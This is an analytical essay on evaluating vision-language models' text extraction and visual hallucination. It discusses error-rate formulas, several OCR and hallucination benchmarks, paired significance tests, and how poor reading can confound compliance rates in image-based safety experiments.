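Most studies of text extraction report a character error rate (CER). Software finds the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn the model's output into the true text, then divides by the length of the true text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of characters the model replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of characters in the true text. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words.

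Suppose an invoice contains the line "Total due 1,480" and the model writes "Total due 1,430". The line has 15 characters, including the spaces and the comma, and one of them is wrong, so the CER is 1/15 ≈ 6.7%. One of the three words is wrong, so the WER is 33%. If the line belongs to a page of 2,000 characters and the model copies everything else correctly, the CER for the page is 1/2,000 = 0.05%, even though the amount due is wrong by 50.

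Suppose a model copies a 2,000-character page correctly and then adds 4,000 characters in a repetition loop. The character error rate (CER) divides the number of character edits by the length of the correct text, so it is 4,000/2,000 = 200%, twice the 100% that a blank output would score. Some benchmarks divide by the longer of the two texts instead, which gives 4,000/6,000 ≈ 67% and can never exceed 100%. Error rates from different studies are hard to compare unless each study states what it divides by.

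Both rates also depend on reading order. If a model transcribes the right-hand column of a page before the left-hand one, the output can need hundreds of edits even if every word is correct.

### Low error rates with invented text

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open systems on 175 pages from an archive of the Uruguayan military dictatorship (1973–1985). The archive is mostly typewritten reports, and the microfilm scans are noisy and purely black and white. Human rights investigators use such archives to identify victims, so one wrong name can do more harm than many punctuation errors.

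| System | Type | Mean CER | Median CER | Mean WER | Median WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, reasoning | general vision-language model | 11.2% | 1.7% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | general vision-language model | 10.1% | 3.3% | 24.3% | 9.4% |
| Surya-OCR | vision-language model for text extraction | 8.9% | 4.0% | 19.1% | 11.4% |
| DocTR | traditional OCR | 10.2% | 5.7% | 31.4% | 25.2% |
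| Tesseract | traditional OCR | 20.9% | 11.9% | 41.2% | 29.6% |

Qwen 3.6 has the best median CER, but its mean is more than six times its median, so it must have failed badly on some pages. If 90% of the pages had a CER of 1.7%, the other 10% would have to average about 96%, close to the score for a blank output.

Comparing the word error rate (WER) with the character error rate (CER) hints at the type of error. One wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong, so scattered letter errors push the WER well above the CER. Missing or extra passages raise both about equally. DocTR's mean WER is 3.1 times its mean CER, while Qwen's is only 1.4 times. This suggests that DocTR mostly misread letters and that most of Qwen's average error came from missing or extra passages.

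Gardella and colleagues' conclusion that vision-language models consistently outperform traditional systems is broadly true of the medians and of word errors. But DocTR, a traditional system, has a lower mean CER than nine of the 14 vision-language set-ups, so an archive that can't risk losing a page might reasonably prefer it.

The study counts an error as a hallucination if the output is plausible as language but has no direct visual support, or contradicts what is on the page. Writing a word that fits the context but isn't on the page is a hallucination, whereas reading a faded "e" as a "c" is an ordinary recognition error. The distinction works well for words but poorly for numbers, because almost any number is plausible.

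Gardella and colleagues then looked through the transcriptions and found several kinds of error that barely affect the CER:

- **Corrected spelling.** Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", so a reader can't assume that it either preserves or corrects the original.
- **Added text.** Models added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear. In a patch with no recoverable text, most of the models compared wrote plausible words, and different models wrote different ones. The prompt had told models that accept free-form instructions to mark unreadable text and not to invent any.
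- **Changed meaning.** Models replaced a person's name with another name, or one country with another, usually where the print was legible.

Average scores show little about the kinds of errors a model makes. Surya-OCR had the lowest mean character error rate (CER) and corrected spelling less often than the other vision-language models, but it tended to turn unclear Spanish into English words and invented text in an unreadable patch. DocTR kept the original misspellings but misread some of the text.

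An invented name of 15 characters adds only 0.75 percentage points to the CER of a 2,000-character page. Surya's median CER corresponds to 80 edits on such a page, so the name would be easy to miss among them. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so their study can't show which system makes the fewest.

### Giving credit for a gap

Under ordinary scoring, a model can even get a better score by guessing text it can't see. Suppose a stain hides the "t" and the "i" in "Beautiful". A model that guesses the word correctly gets a CER of zero, while one that leaves two spaces gets 2/9 ≈ 22%. The guess is harmless here, but the same scoring also rewards a lucky guess at a hidden digit in a price.

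He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a benchmark called KIE-HVQA that gives credit for the gap. It has 400 test questions about documents such as identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. He and colleagues located the individual characters of the answers in the images, then blurred or covered some of them. To check the damage, they had several models judge whether each character was still visible. The correct answer treats three kinds of character differently:

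- The model should copy a legible character.
- It should also copy a partly obscured character that a person could still recognise, but flag it as unclear.
- It should leave a space for a character that nobody could recognise.

The score for the final text is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the longer text. For "Beautiful", the version with the gap now scores 100% and the guess scores 1 − 2/9 ≈ 78%. A second score covers the clear characters and a third covers the unclear ones, and the average combines all three.

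He and colleagues used the same scores to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples in which a model reasons about what is visible, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward that combined the three scores.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
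| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.0 | 24.2 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The trained model scored 28 points higher than GPT-4o. Its gain over the untrained version is less certain, because the published results list the same scores for the untrained version and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so one of those rows is probably a mistake. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. When the reward covered only the clear characters, the score on unclear ones fell to 44.2, lower than before reinforcement learning.

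He et al. describe the result as an improvement in hallucination-free accuracy, but the scores probably also measure whether a model knows the expected answer format. GPT-4o did worse on clear characters than on unclear ones, which makes little sense if the difficulty was reading. InternVL3-78B averaged only 7.0, slightly below the 8.2 of the 8-billion-parameter version. The trained model had practised the format, partly on receipts from a collection that also supplied test images, so some of its lead may come from following the format. The benchmark doesn't separately report how often each model invented a character.

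The training didn't noticeably harm the model's ordinary reading. On three standard sets of questions about scenes, documents and key information, the trained model's scores stayed within two points of the original's (183 against 182 on key information).

### What a benchmark average covers

*OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, tests much more than transcription. Its 23 tasks cover eight abilities, including recognising text, parsing tables, solving mathematics problems and reasoning about what a text means. The public set has 10,000 questions in English and Chinese.

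An average score can obscure how well a model does at the task that matters for a given use. GPT-4o averaged 46.5 on the public English questions. It scored 61.2 for recognising text but 0 for text spotting, which requires giving the coordinates of every piece of text along with its content. Without text spotting, its average would be 53.1. For a researcher who only needs the words, the recognition score is more relevant than the average.

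Some of the scoring rules are also lenient about invented text. For answers of fewer than five words, the software usually checks only whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the reply. "The total is either 1,480 or 1,430" would count as correct if either number were right. The score for long passages averages four measures. One of them, METEOR, was developed for translation and gives credit for synonyms, which are errors in a transcription.

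Fu and colleagues also collected and labelled a private set of 1,500 images, so that developers can't train on them. They report similar trends on the public and private sets. But in the main comparison, 12 of the 13 open models had lower average scores for English on the private set, while four of the five commercial models had slightly higher ones.

| Model | English average, public | English average, private |
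| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3-14B (open) | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 46.7 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 47.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.2 | 47.5 |

Harder private questions alone should have lowered the commercial models' scores too. The open models may have dropped because they had trained on more of the public material, much of which comes from 81 academic datasets. Scores for individual abilities changed less predictably. For recognising Chinese text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 75.3 to 24.4, but another open model, GLM-4V-9B, rose from 24.4 to 60.6, so the two sets must also differ in other ways.

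Fu and colleagues note that commercial models sometimes refuse a question because of a safety filter, which can bias their scores relative to those of open models that always answer. If refusals count as errors, a model that refuses 10% of questions and gets 90% of the others right scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Excluding refusals gives 90%, but this can overstate the ability of a model that refuses the hardest questions. Neither score shows whether the model could read the text in the questions it refused.

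### Reading a text and using it

A model may transcribe a page correctly and still fail to use the information on it. One way to measure this is to ask the same questions with the text typed and with the text in a picture.

Clavié and Brand (2025), in *TIL*, introduced ReadBench, which turns the passages or answer options of existing text-only benchmarks into page images and keeps the questions as typed text. Most of the nine models lost a little accuracy on inputs shorter than a page, and all lost much more on longer inputs. GPT-4o lost relatively little throughout.

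Low resolution doesn't seem to explain the losses, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well with A4 pages 595 and 2,481 pixels wide. This is consistent with the evidence that shrinking a page causes misreadings, because a model can often answer a question after misreading a few letters.

Clavié and Brand also found little overlap between the models' failures. More than a third of the questions produced a mismatch between typed and pictured text in only one model, and none did so in all nine. They infer that the causes differ between models. But random variation between two attempts at the same question would also produce little overlap, so the finding is hard to interpret without repeated runs.

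Moving the question into the picture can also lower accuracy. In *SimpleOCR*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026) drew the question below the original image and typed only a general instruction to answer it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by an average of 6.9 points across four benchmarks, and by 12.7 points on the worst. Training the model on questions drawn into the image helped slightly even when the test questions were typed. It averaged 52.6% on four unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 51.2% after the same training with typed questions.

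### Shorter answers to pictured problems

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model that can read a text but doesn't use it well. Seven models were given 1,319 school mathematics problems, either typed or as black text on a white picture. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of the typed problems but only 30.7% of the pictured ones. Its answers averaged 617 characters for typed problems and 32 for pictured ones. In one case, it worked out a hiker's required speed step by step when the problem was typed, but gave only a wrong number when the same problem was in a picture.

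Sun and colleagues then tried several ways to help the models solve problems shown as pictures. For the "two steps" column below, the model transcribed the picture and then received its transcription as typed text. For the next column, it transcribed and solved the problem in a single reply. For the last column, the picture also contained a request to think step by step.

| Model | Typed | Pictured | Two steps | One reply | Step by step |
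| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% | 56.9% | 87.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% | 73.9% | 70.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 55.1% | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% | 77.9% | not tested |

The two-step result rules out poor reading as the main cause for Qwen3-VL-8B. The model solved nearly all the problems from its own transcriptions, so the transcriptions must have contained what it needed. Sun and colleagues conclude that image input suppresses step-by-step reasoning, and asking the model to think step by step recovered most of the loss.

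The explanation fits some models better than others. InternVL3-8B scored 35 points lower on pictured problems than on typed ones, although its answers to the pictured problems were slightly longer (142 words against 131). Pixtral solved hardly any problems in either form until it received further instructions, so the picture was not its main obstacle. InternVL3.5-8B and GPT-5.2 had no such gap between the two forms, and GPT-5.2 did worse when asked to transcribe first.

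Scores also depend on the wording and placement of the instructions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the problems when the picture contained both the problem and the instructions, but 4.5% when the instructions were given as text alongside the picture. The instructions were to put only the final answer inside a pair of tags, which the model may have interpreted as a request to skip the working.

A low transcription error rate is weak evidence that a model will solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues used a handwriting font, Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed a sample of 50 mathematics problems with a character error rate (CER) of 1.4% but solved only 48% of them. It was not noticeably more likely to fail on problems with more transcription errors, but the sample is too small to rule out that an occasional misread digit changed the answer.

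Real documents gave different results from rendered text. On questions about research papers, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.8% with images of the pages and 53.3% with typed text. On 100 questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 95.0% with typed text, 95.5% when Sun and colleagues rendered the original passage as a picture, and 84.5% with screenshots. The screenshots sometimes contained a different version of the passage, which probably explains the lower score better than any difficulty with images.

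Training can close the accuracy gap between typed and pictured problems. Sun and colleagues collected Qwen3-VL-8B's correct solutions to typed problems and trained the model to produce them from pictures of the same problems. Training with the vision encoder left unchanged raised accuracy on pictured problems from 30.7% to 92.7%. Training only the encoder raised it to 85.3%, so the experiment doesn't show that the language model alone causes the errors.

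### Measures to report together

The same 2,000-character page shows why the CER needs other measures beside it:

| Output | CER | What the CER doesn't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong digit in the total | 0.05% | The amount is wrong |
| A 15-character name added to a list | 0.75% | The person is not in the document |
| The last 500 characters missing | 25% | The rest is a perfect copy |
| A one-sentence refusal | nearly 100% | The model may have read the page |
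| A perfect copy, then a 4,000-character loop | 200% | The text before the loop is usable |

A useful report on text extraction would therefore include six measures:

- **Error rate.** Give both the mean and the median over all pages, and state whether the calculation divides by the true text or the longer one.
- **Exact match on key fields.** Choose the names, dates and amounts that matter before running the test, and count a field as correct only if every character matches. Gardella and colleagues recommend scoring such items separately. Even a small error rate per field adds up. In Pelgrom and Grahn's receipt study, GPT-4o got 4.3% of values wrong. If those errors were independent, about 20% of receipts would have at least one wrong value among the five.
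- **Invented text.** The number of added characters, I, reveals extra passages, but a swapped name counts as a substitution. Someone has to compare at least a sample of the output with the pages. Including some unreadable patches, where the correct output is a gap, makes inventions easier to count.
- **Omissions.** Report the share of characters left out, D/N. Separate the gaps that the model marked as illegible from text that it dropped without comment.
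- **Refusals.** Count replies that decline the whole task separately from failed transcriptions, and give the other scores both with and without them.
- **Loops.** State the rule for detecting a loop and the share of outputs that meet it. Keep those outputs in the total, because leaving them out can make a model that often fails look accurate.

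## Are newer models better?

Newer models read text much better than the LLaVA models of 2023 and early 2024, but progress on plain transcription has been uneven since then. The usual hallucination benchmarks are a poor guide to progress, because LLaVA-1.5 already does well on one of them. Newer models are more likely to notice when an object in a picture is replaced, but they still often report things that are no longer there.

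### Reading text

The fairest comparison is between generations of the same family at the same size. The next two tables compare Qwen models this way on DocVQA, which tests questions about scanned documents, and OCRBench, which has 1,000 one-point questions about text in images. The scores for Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL come from *InternVL3.5* (2025), a report on a rival family. Those for Qwen3-VL come from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, and the one for Qwen3.5 comes from the OCR survey by Li and colleagues. A dash marks a missing score, and the tables do not include LLaVA-1.5.

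| DocVQA score | 2B–3B | 7B | 72B | 235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 90.1 | 94.5 | 96.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.4 | – |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | – | – | – | 97.1 |

| OCRBench score | 2B–3B | 7B | 72B | 235B or larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 809 | 866 | 877 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | 797 | 864 | 885 | – |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | – | – | – | 920 |
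| Qwen3.5 (2026) | – | – | – | 931 |

Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL score almost the same at both 7 and 72 billion parameters. The later gains come from models more than three times as large, so size may explain part of them. Settings also affect the scores. The Qwen3-VL scores are for the version that answers directly. The version that reasons first scored only 875 on OCRBench, below Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

Models have little room left to improve on DocVQA, since people score 98.1. But a model with a high score can still misread text when the images are altered. When Fu and colleagues rotated the DocVQA images, InternVL3-14B's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 35.2%.

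Their own benchmark, OCRBench v2, is harder and covers LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5. The middle column below averages only the six abilities that don't require the model to give coordinates.

| OCRBench v2, public set | English | English, without coordinate tasks | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 31.5 | 38.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.4 | 57.6 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.7 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

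Qwen2.5-VL has a lower English average than Qwen2-VL, but the whole drop comes from the two abilities that involve locating text, where scores fell from 47.9 to 25.7 and from 17.5 to 1.2. The benchmark's prompt specifies coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Qwen3-VL uses that scale, but according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Qwen2.5-VL did not. So Qwen2.5-VL may often have found the right place but given its coordinates on the wrong scale.

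*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison for late 2026. It tested 45 open models and Gemini 3.8 Flash on documents in five European languages. Its text-extraction score is 100 minus the character error rate in per cent, with a minimum of zero.

| Model | Text extraction | Conversion to Markdown | Average of 13 tasks |
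| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.6 | 44.7 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.2 | 70.3 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.2 | 81.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.8 | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.6 | 88.5 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8 | 71.1 | 65.8 |

Gemma improved a great deal between generations at nearly the same size. Among the Qwen models, the newest had the best average, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the best text extraction of all the systems tested. Repetition loops could explain Qwen3-VL's lower text extraction score, because a long loop reduces a page's score to zero. Looping on about 7% more pages than Qwen2.5-VL would be enough to produce the 5.4-point gap, but studies disagree about which of the two generations loops more.

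The benchmark also favours Qwen, because a Qwen3.5 model wrote most of the reference answers. Qwen models averaged 7.8 points more than models of the same size from other families. Their advantage was 16.0 points on Markdown conversion, but averaged 2.7 on the two tasks that don't compare the output's wording or format with a reference. Qwen3.6's gain in Markdown may therefore partly reflect a style it shares with the reference answers.

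Small specialised systems do best at transcribing whole pages. On OmniDocBench v1.6, according to Li and colleagues, general-purpose models scored between 83.76 and 93.70 as of October 2026, and eight selected specialised systems scored between 93.26 and 96.91. The selected systems that scored above 95 all have at most 1.2 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL scored 0.143 on an earlier version of the benchmark, according to its own report, but lower is better on that version, so the result cannot be compared with the scores above.

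A benchmark can also miss a fault. Li and colleagues report that a bug kept blank pages out of the training data for olmOCR 2, a text-extraction model, and the model then invented text when given a blank page. Its developers fixed the bug and retrained the model, but the benchmark scores stayed the same.

### Object hallucination

Old and new models score almost the same on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports POPE results for seven open models tested under one protocol, but not for Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL. The table gives the accuracy of six of the seven on clear and damaged images.

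| POPE accuracy | Clear image | No image | 75% covered in black | 75% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 50% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94% | 57% | 80% | 54% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 50% | 80% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 50% | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% | 50% | 78% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 50% | 81% | 60% |

With a clear image, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores within four points of every other model. Either newer models hallucinate objects nearly as often as models did in 2023, or POPE is too easy to show the improvement.

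HallusionBench, which pairs original and edited images, leaves more room at the top. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives these scores:

| HallusionBench score | With reasoning | With little or no reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.7 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.4 | 55.1 |

All five models date from 2025, so the table cannot show a trend over generations. Ahmed and colleagues measured 56.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they used their own software and a much smaller model, so the difference between that score and Qwen3-VL's would not measure progress. The table does show how much the reasoning setting matters, since GPT-5 is third with reasoning and last without it.

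### When the object is replaced

Lan and colleagues tested how much of the image a model needs to do well on POPE. Accuracy fell to about chance without an image, so the models were not answering from the text alone. But deleting three quarters of the visual tokens at random lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about three points. Lan and colleagues note that the encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens may carry some of what the deleted ones held. The small drop therefore doesn't mean that the models ignore most of the picture.

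They then took only the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and edited the object each question was about. They blacked out the object's exact shape, covered the object with a black box, or used Gemini 3 to replace it with something unrelated.

| Share of "yes" answers | Original | Shape blacked out | Black box | Object replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
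| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |

Only the last column counts clear errors. When the object is blacked out, "yes" can be a sensible guess, because a black shape can still have the outline of a baseball glove, and a black box on a player's hand may well hide one. When the glove has been replaced with something else, the answer should be "no". Some "yes" answers could still be right, for instance if the edit replaced one chair and left another in view.

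Every newer model noticed the replacement more often than LLaVA-1.5-7B. Within Qwen3-VL, the larger models did no better than the smallest, but the difference between 27% and 35% may be chance. If this test used the same 117 images as a related analysis in the paper, the margin of error would be about 12 points. The 36-point difference between LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B is much larger than that.

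LLaVA-1.5 does not come last on every benchmark. On MME, another set of yes-or-no questions, it said "yes" when asked about objects hidden by a box 20% of the time, compared with 27% to 45% for the other six models. It also said "yes" least often when asked about the original images.

A model's probabilities can change even when its answer doesn't. Lan and colleagues measured the margin log p(yes) − log p(no), which shrank after every edit but mostly stayed above its level without an image. They also asked an open question about which objects were present. After the replacement, the median rank of the original object's name among possible next tokens fell from 85 to 458. They take the low starting rank as a sign that the models represent the object only weakly. It could also mean that the photographs contain many objects, or that replies tend to begin with words such as "The". The fall in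 rank is better evidence, and it suggests that the models did detect the edit.

Finally, they added "unknown" as a third possible answer:

| Share of "unknown" answers | Clear image | No image | 75% covered in black | 75% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Molmo-7B | 1% | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
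| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 0% | 5% | 81% |

Six of the seven models never answered "unknown" when they were given no image, although it was the only sensible answer. This fits the high mirage rates of frontier models in the Stanford study. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 did answer "unknown" for very noisy images. They also lost the most accuracy to noise, so that answer was justified. The two smaller Qwen3-VL models almost never gave it, which suggests that being from a newer generation isn't enough to make a model answer "unknown" when it should.

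### When a part is missing

*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of nine deployed models, run in October 2026. The test pairs 452 edited photographs of ordinary objects with their originals. Each edit removes one part that the object needs to work, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. The models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Three people answered the same questions without knowing which images had been edited.

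For the last column of the table, the model received the image again, along with its first answer and a correct report that a simulated object detector had not found the part. The model could then change its answer.

| Model | Originals correct | Missing part noticed | Noticed after the detector's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 76.3% |
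| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 61.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.7% |
| People | 100% | 97.6% | – |

The models recognised the parts almost perfectly when they were present, so the failures on edited images don't come from unfamiliar names or poor photographs. All nine models missed the same 73 parts. The figure for people somewhat overstates how well they do, because Luo and colleagues re-edited an image when at least two of the three annotators thought the part was still visible.

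The wording of the question doesn't explain the result either. The ranking of five of the models stayed the same when they had to list every part they could see, without a hint about which part mattered.

GPT-6.1 Sol's result contrasts with its behaviour on images that conflict with expectations, such as the pirate's eagle, where its answers matched what the image showed for 90% of the clear images. The eagle is visible, whereas a missing handlebar leaves only background, and the rest of the bicycle still suggests that there should be one.

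The detector's report helped every model, but between 44% and 85% of the initially wrong answers stayed wrong. Because the report was always true, the test cannot distinguish a model that re-examined the image from one that deferred to the detector.

The closest thing to a comparison of generations is between two Qwen models. With the same prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 2025, detected 29.4% of the missing parts, less than half the rate of Qwen3.8 Omni Flash. The two models may also differ in size.

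Luo and colleagues also used a linear probe on the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe distinguished edited images from originals better than the model's answers did, which could mean that the activations encode the missing part's absence even when the answers don't report it. But the probe may have picked up traces of the editing. On the visual tokens, a probe did as well on a patch far from the missing part as on the place where the part had been.

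### Failures that change kind

As models improve, the kinds of failure that remain may also change. In *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) studied agents that answer questions about an image by searching the web. Four models attempted the same 200 tasks, with up to ten tool calls per task. Another language model then judged whether each answer was correct and whether the run contained any of six hidden failures, such as citing a page that doesn't support the answer.

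| Model | Runs with a final answer | Correct, all runs | Correct, answered runs | Correct with no hidden failure, answered runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 20.0% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62% | 39.0% | 61.3% | 54.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gain is 29.7 points among runs that produced an answer, but 17.5 points among all runs, because Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its tool calls without answering in 38% of its runs.

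Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rates of citing irrelevant pages and of relying on text that contradicted the image. But it had the highest rate of what Wu and colleagues call modality shortcuts, answers that make too little use of the image. They conclude that the kinds of failure change as models become more capable.

The evidence for that shift is weak because it depends on a label that the judges could not apply consistently. When a model from another family judged 100 of the runs again, the two judges agreed about shortcuts in only 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the picture without running an image search, which a judge could mistake for ignoring the picture. But it did need the picture, since it lost 73 of its 75 correct answers when Wu and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones. In the other two cases, the question contained enough information.

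### What spoils a comparison

A new prompt can change a score more than a new model does. Luo and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B that it was a careful visual inspector and asked it to work step by step. The share of missing parts it noticed rose from 29.4% to 45.6%, level with several of the nine deployed models. But it also wrongly called a part missing in 7.5% of originals, up from 2.9%.

Image size has a similar effect. When Fu and colleagues raised the input resolution of InternVL2-8B from 448 to 896 pixels, its score on OCRBench v2 rose by 4.1%. Using one size for every model removes this difference but can lower the scores of models that accept larger images. Gabburo and colleagues limited images to 2.36 million pixels, which would shrink the lower-case letters on the A4 scan described earlier to about 10 pixels tall, half their original height.

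Leaving out failed outputs, as Zhang did with the looping answers to POPE questions, can make an unreliable model look accurate.

Models may also have seen the test questions in training, which may be why most open models scored lower on the private English set of OCRBench v2 than on the public one. Training on similar questions is harder to detect. Qwen's developers trained Qwen3-VL on counting tasks with unexpected answers and on difficult clock faces, to correct false expectations from earlier training. They also dropped mathematics problems that a text-only model could solve. Such training may well make a model rely more on images, but the model could also score higher on unexpected counts because it has practised similar tasks.

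Newer models are often larger too, so gains from size can be mistaken for gains from a newer generation. But in Gabburo and colleagues' results, model family explains 85% of the variation in average scores, while the number of parameters explains 41%. The two best models have 27 billion parameters each and score higher than all the larger ones.

### A paired test on 500 images

Suppose an older and a newer model answer the same question about each of 500 images. Both are right on 360 and both are wrong on 78. Only the newer model is right on 40, and only the older model is right on 22. The newer model gets 400 right (80.0%) and the older 382 (76.4%), a gain of 3.6 points.

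The 438 images on which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 62 would be as likely to favour one as the other, so one would expect a split of about 31 to 31. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

χ² = (40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) = 324 / 62 ≈ 5.23

This gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. An exact calculation, which treats the 62 images as coin tosses, gives about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.5 to 6.7 points, so the newer model is probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

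Both models were tested on the same images, some easy and some hard. Comparing 80.0% with 76.4% as if the images were different ignores this and would give a p-value of about 0.17.

A low p-value doesn't rule out ordinary variation between runs. Luo and colleagues ran each of their nine models twice with the same prompt, and the rates differed by up to 3.9 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the paired test gave p = 0.029, although only the random choice of tokens had changed. With nine independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Running both models several times would show whether a gain of 3.6 points persists.

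The test also assumes that the images are independent. The 452 items in *MissingBench-Verified* come from 175 photographs, and a model that misjudges one part of a bicycle may misjudge others in the same picture. The calculation should therefore treat each photograph as a unit, which usually widens the confidence interval.

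## Which models should a safety experiment use?

Most safety experiments with images need a test model that can read nearly all of the experiment's own pictures. A model that can't read a harmful request usually can't comply with it, so poor reading can lower its compliance rate without making it more careful.

### When poor reading looks like safety

Suppose a researcher puts 100 harmful requests into pictures and sends them to two models. Model A reads 20 of them and complies with half of those, or 10% of the total. Model B reads 95 and complies with a fifth of those, or 19% of the total. Model A is two and a half times as likely to comply with a request it has read, but it looks safer because it reads so few.

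The overall rate mixes reading with compliance:

P(complies) = P(reads) × P(complies | reads) + P(fails to read) × P(complies | fails to read)

The example assumes that the last probability is zero, meaning that neither model complies with a request it can't read.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests read | 20 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Complied, all requests | 10% | 19% |
| Complied, requests read | 50% | 20% |
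| Possible rate if it could read all 100 | 10% to 90% | 19% to 24% |

The last row allows for any behaviour on the unread requests, since Model A might comply with none or all of the other 80 if it could read them. The range is as wide as the share of requests the model didn't read, so the experiment shows a lot about Model B and very little about Model A.

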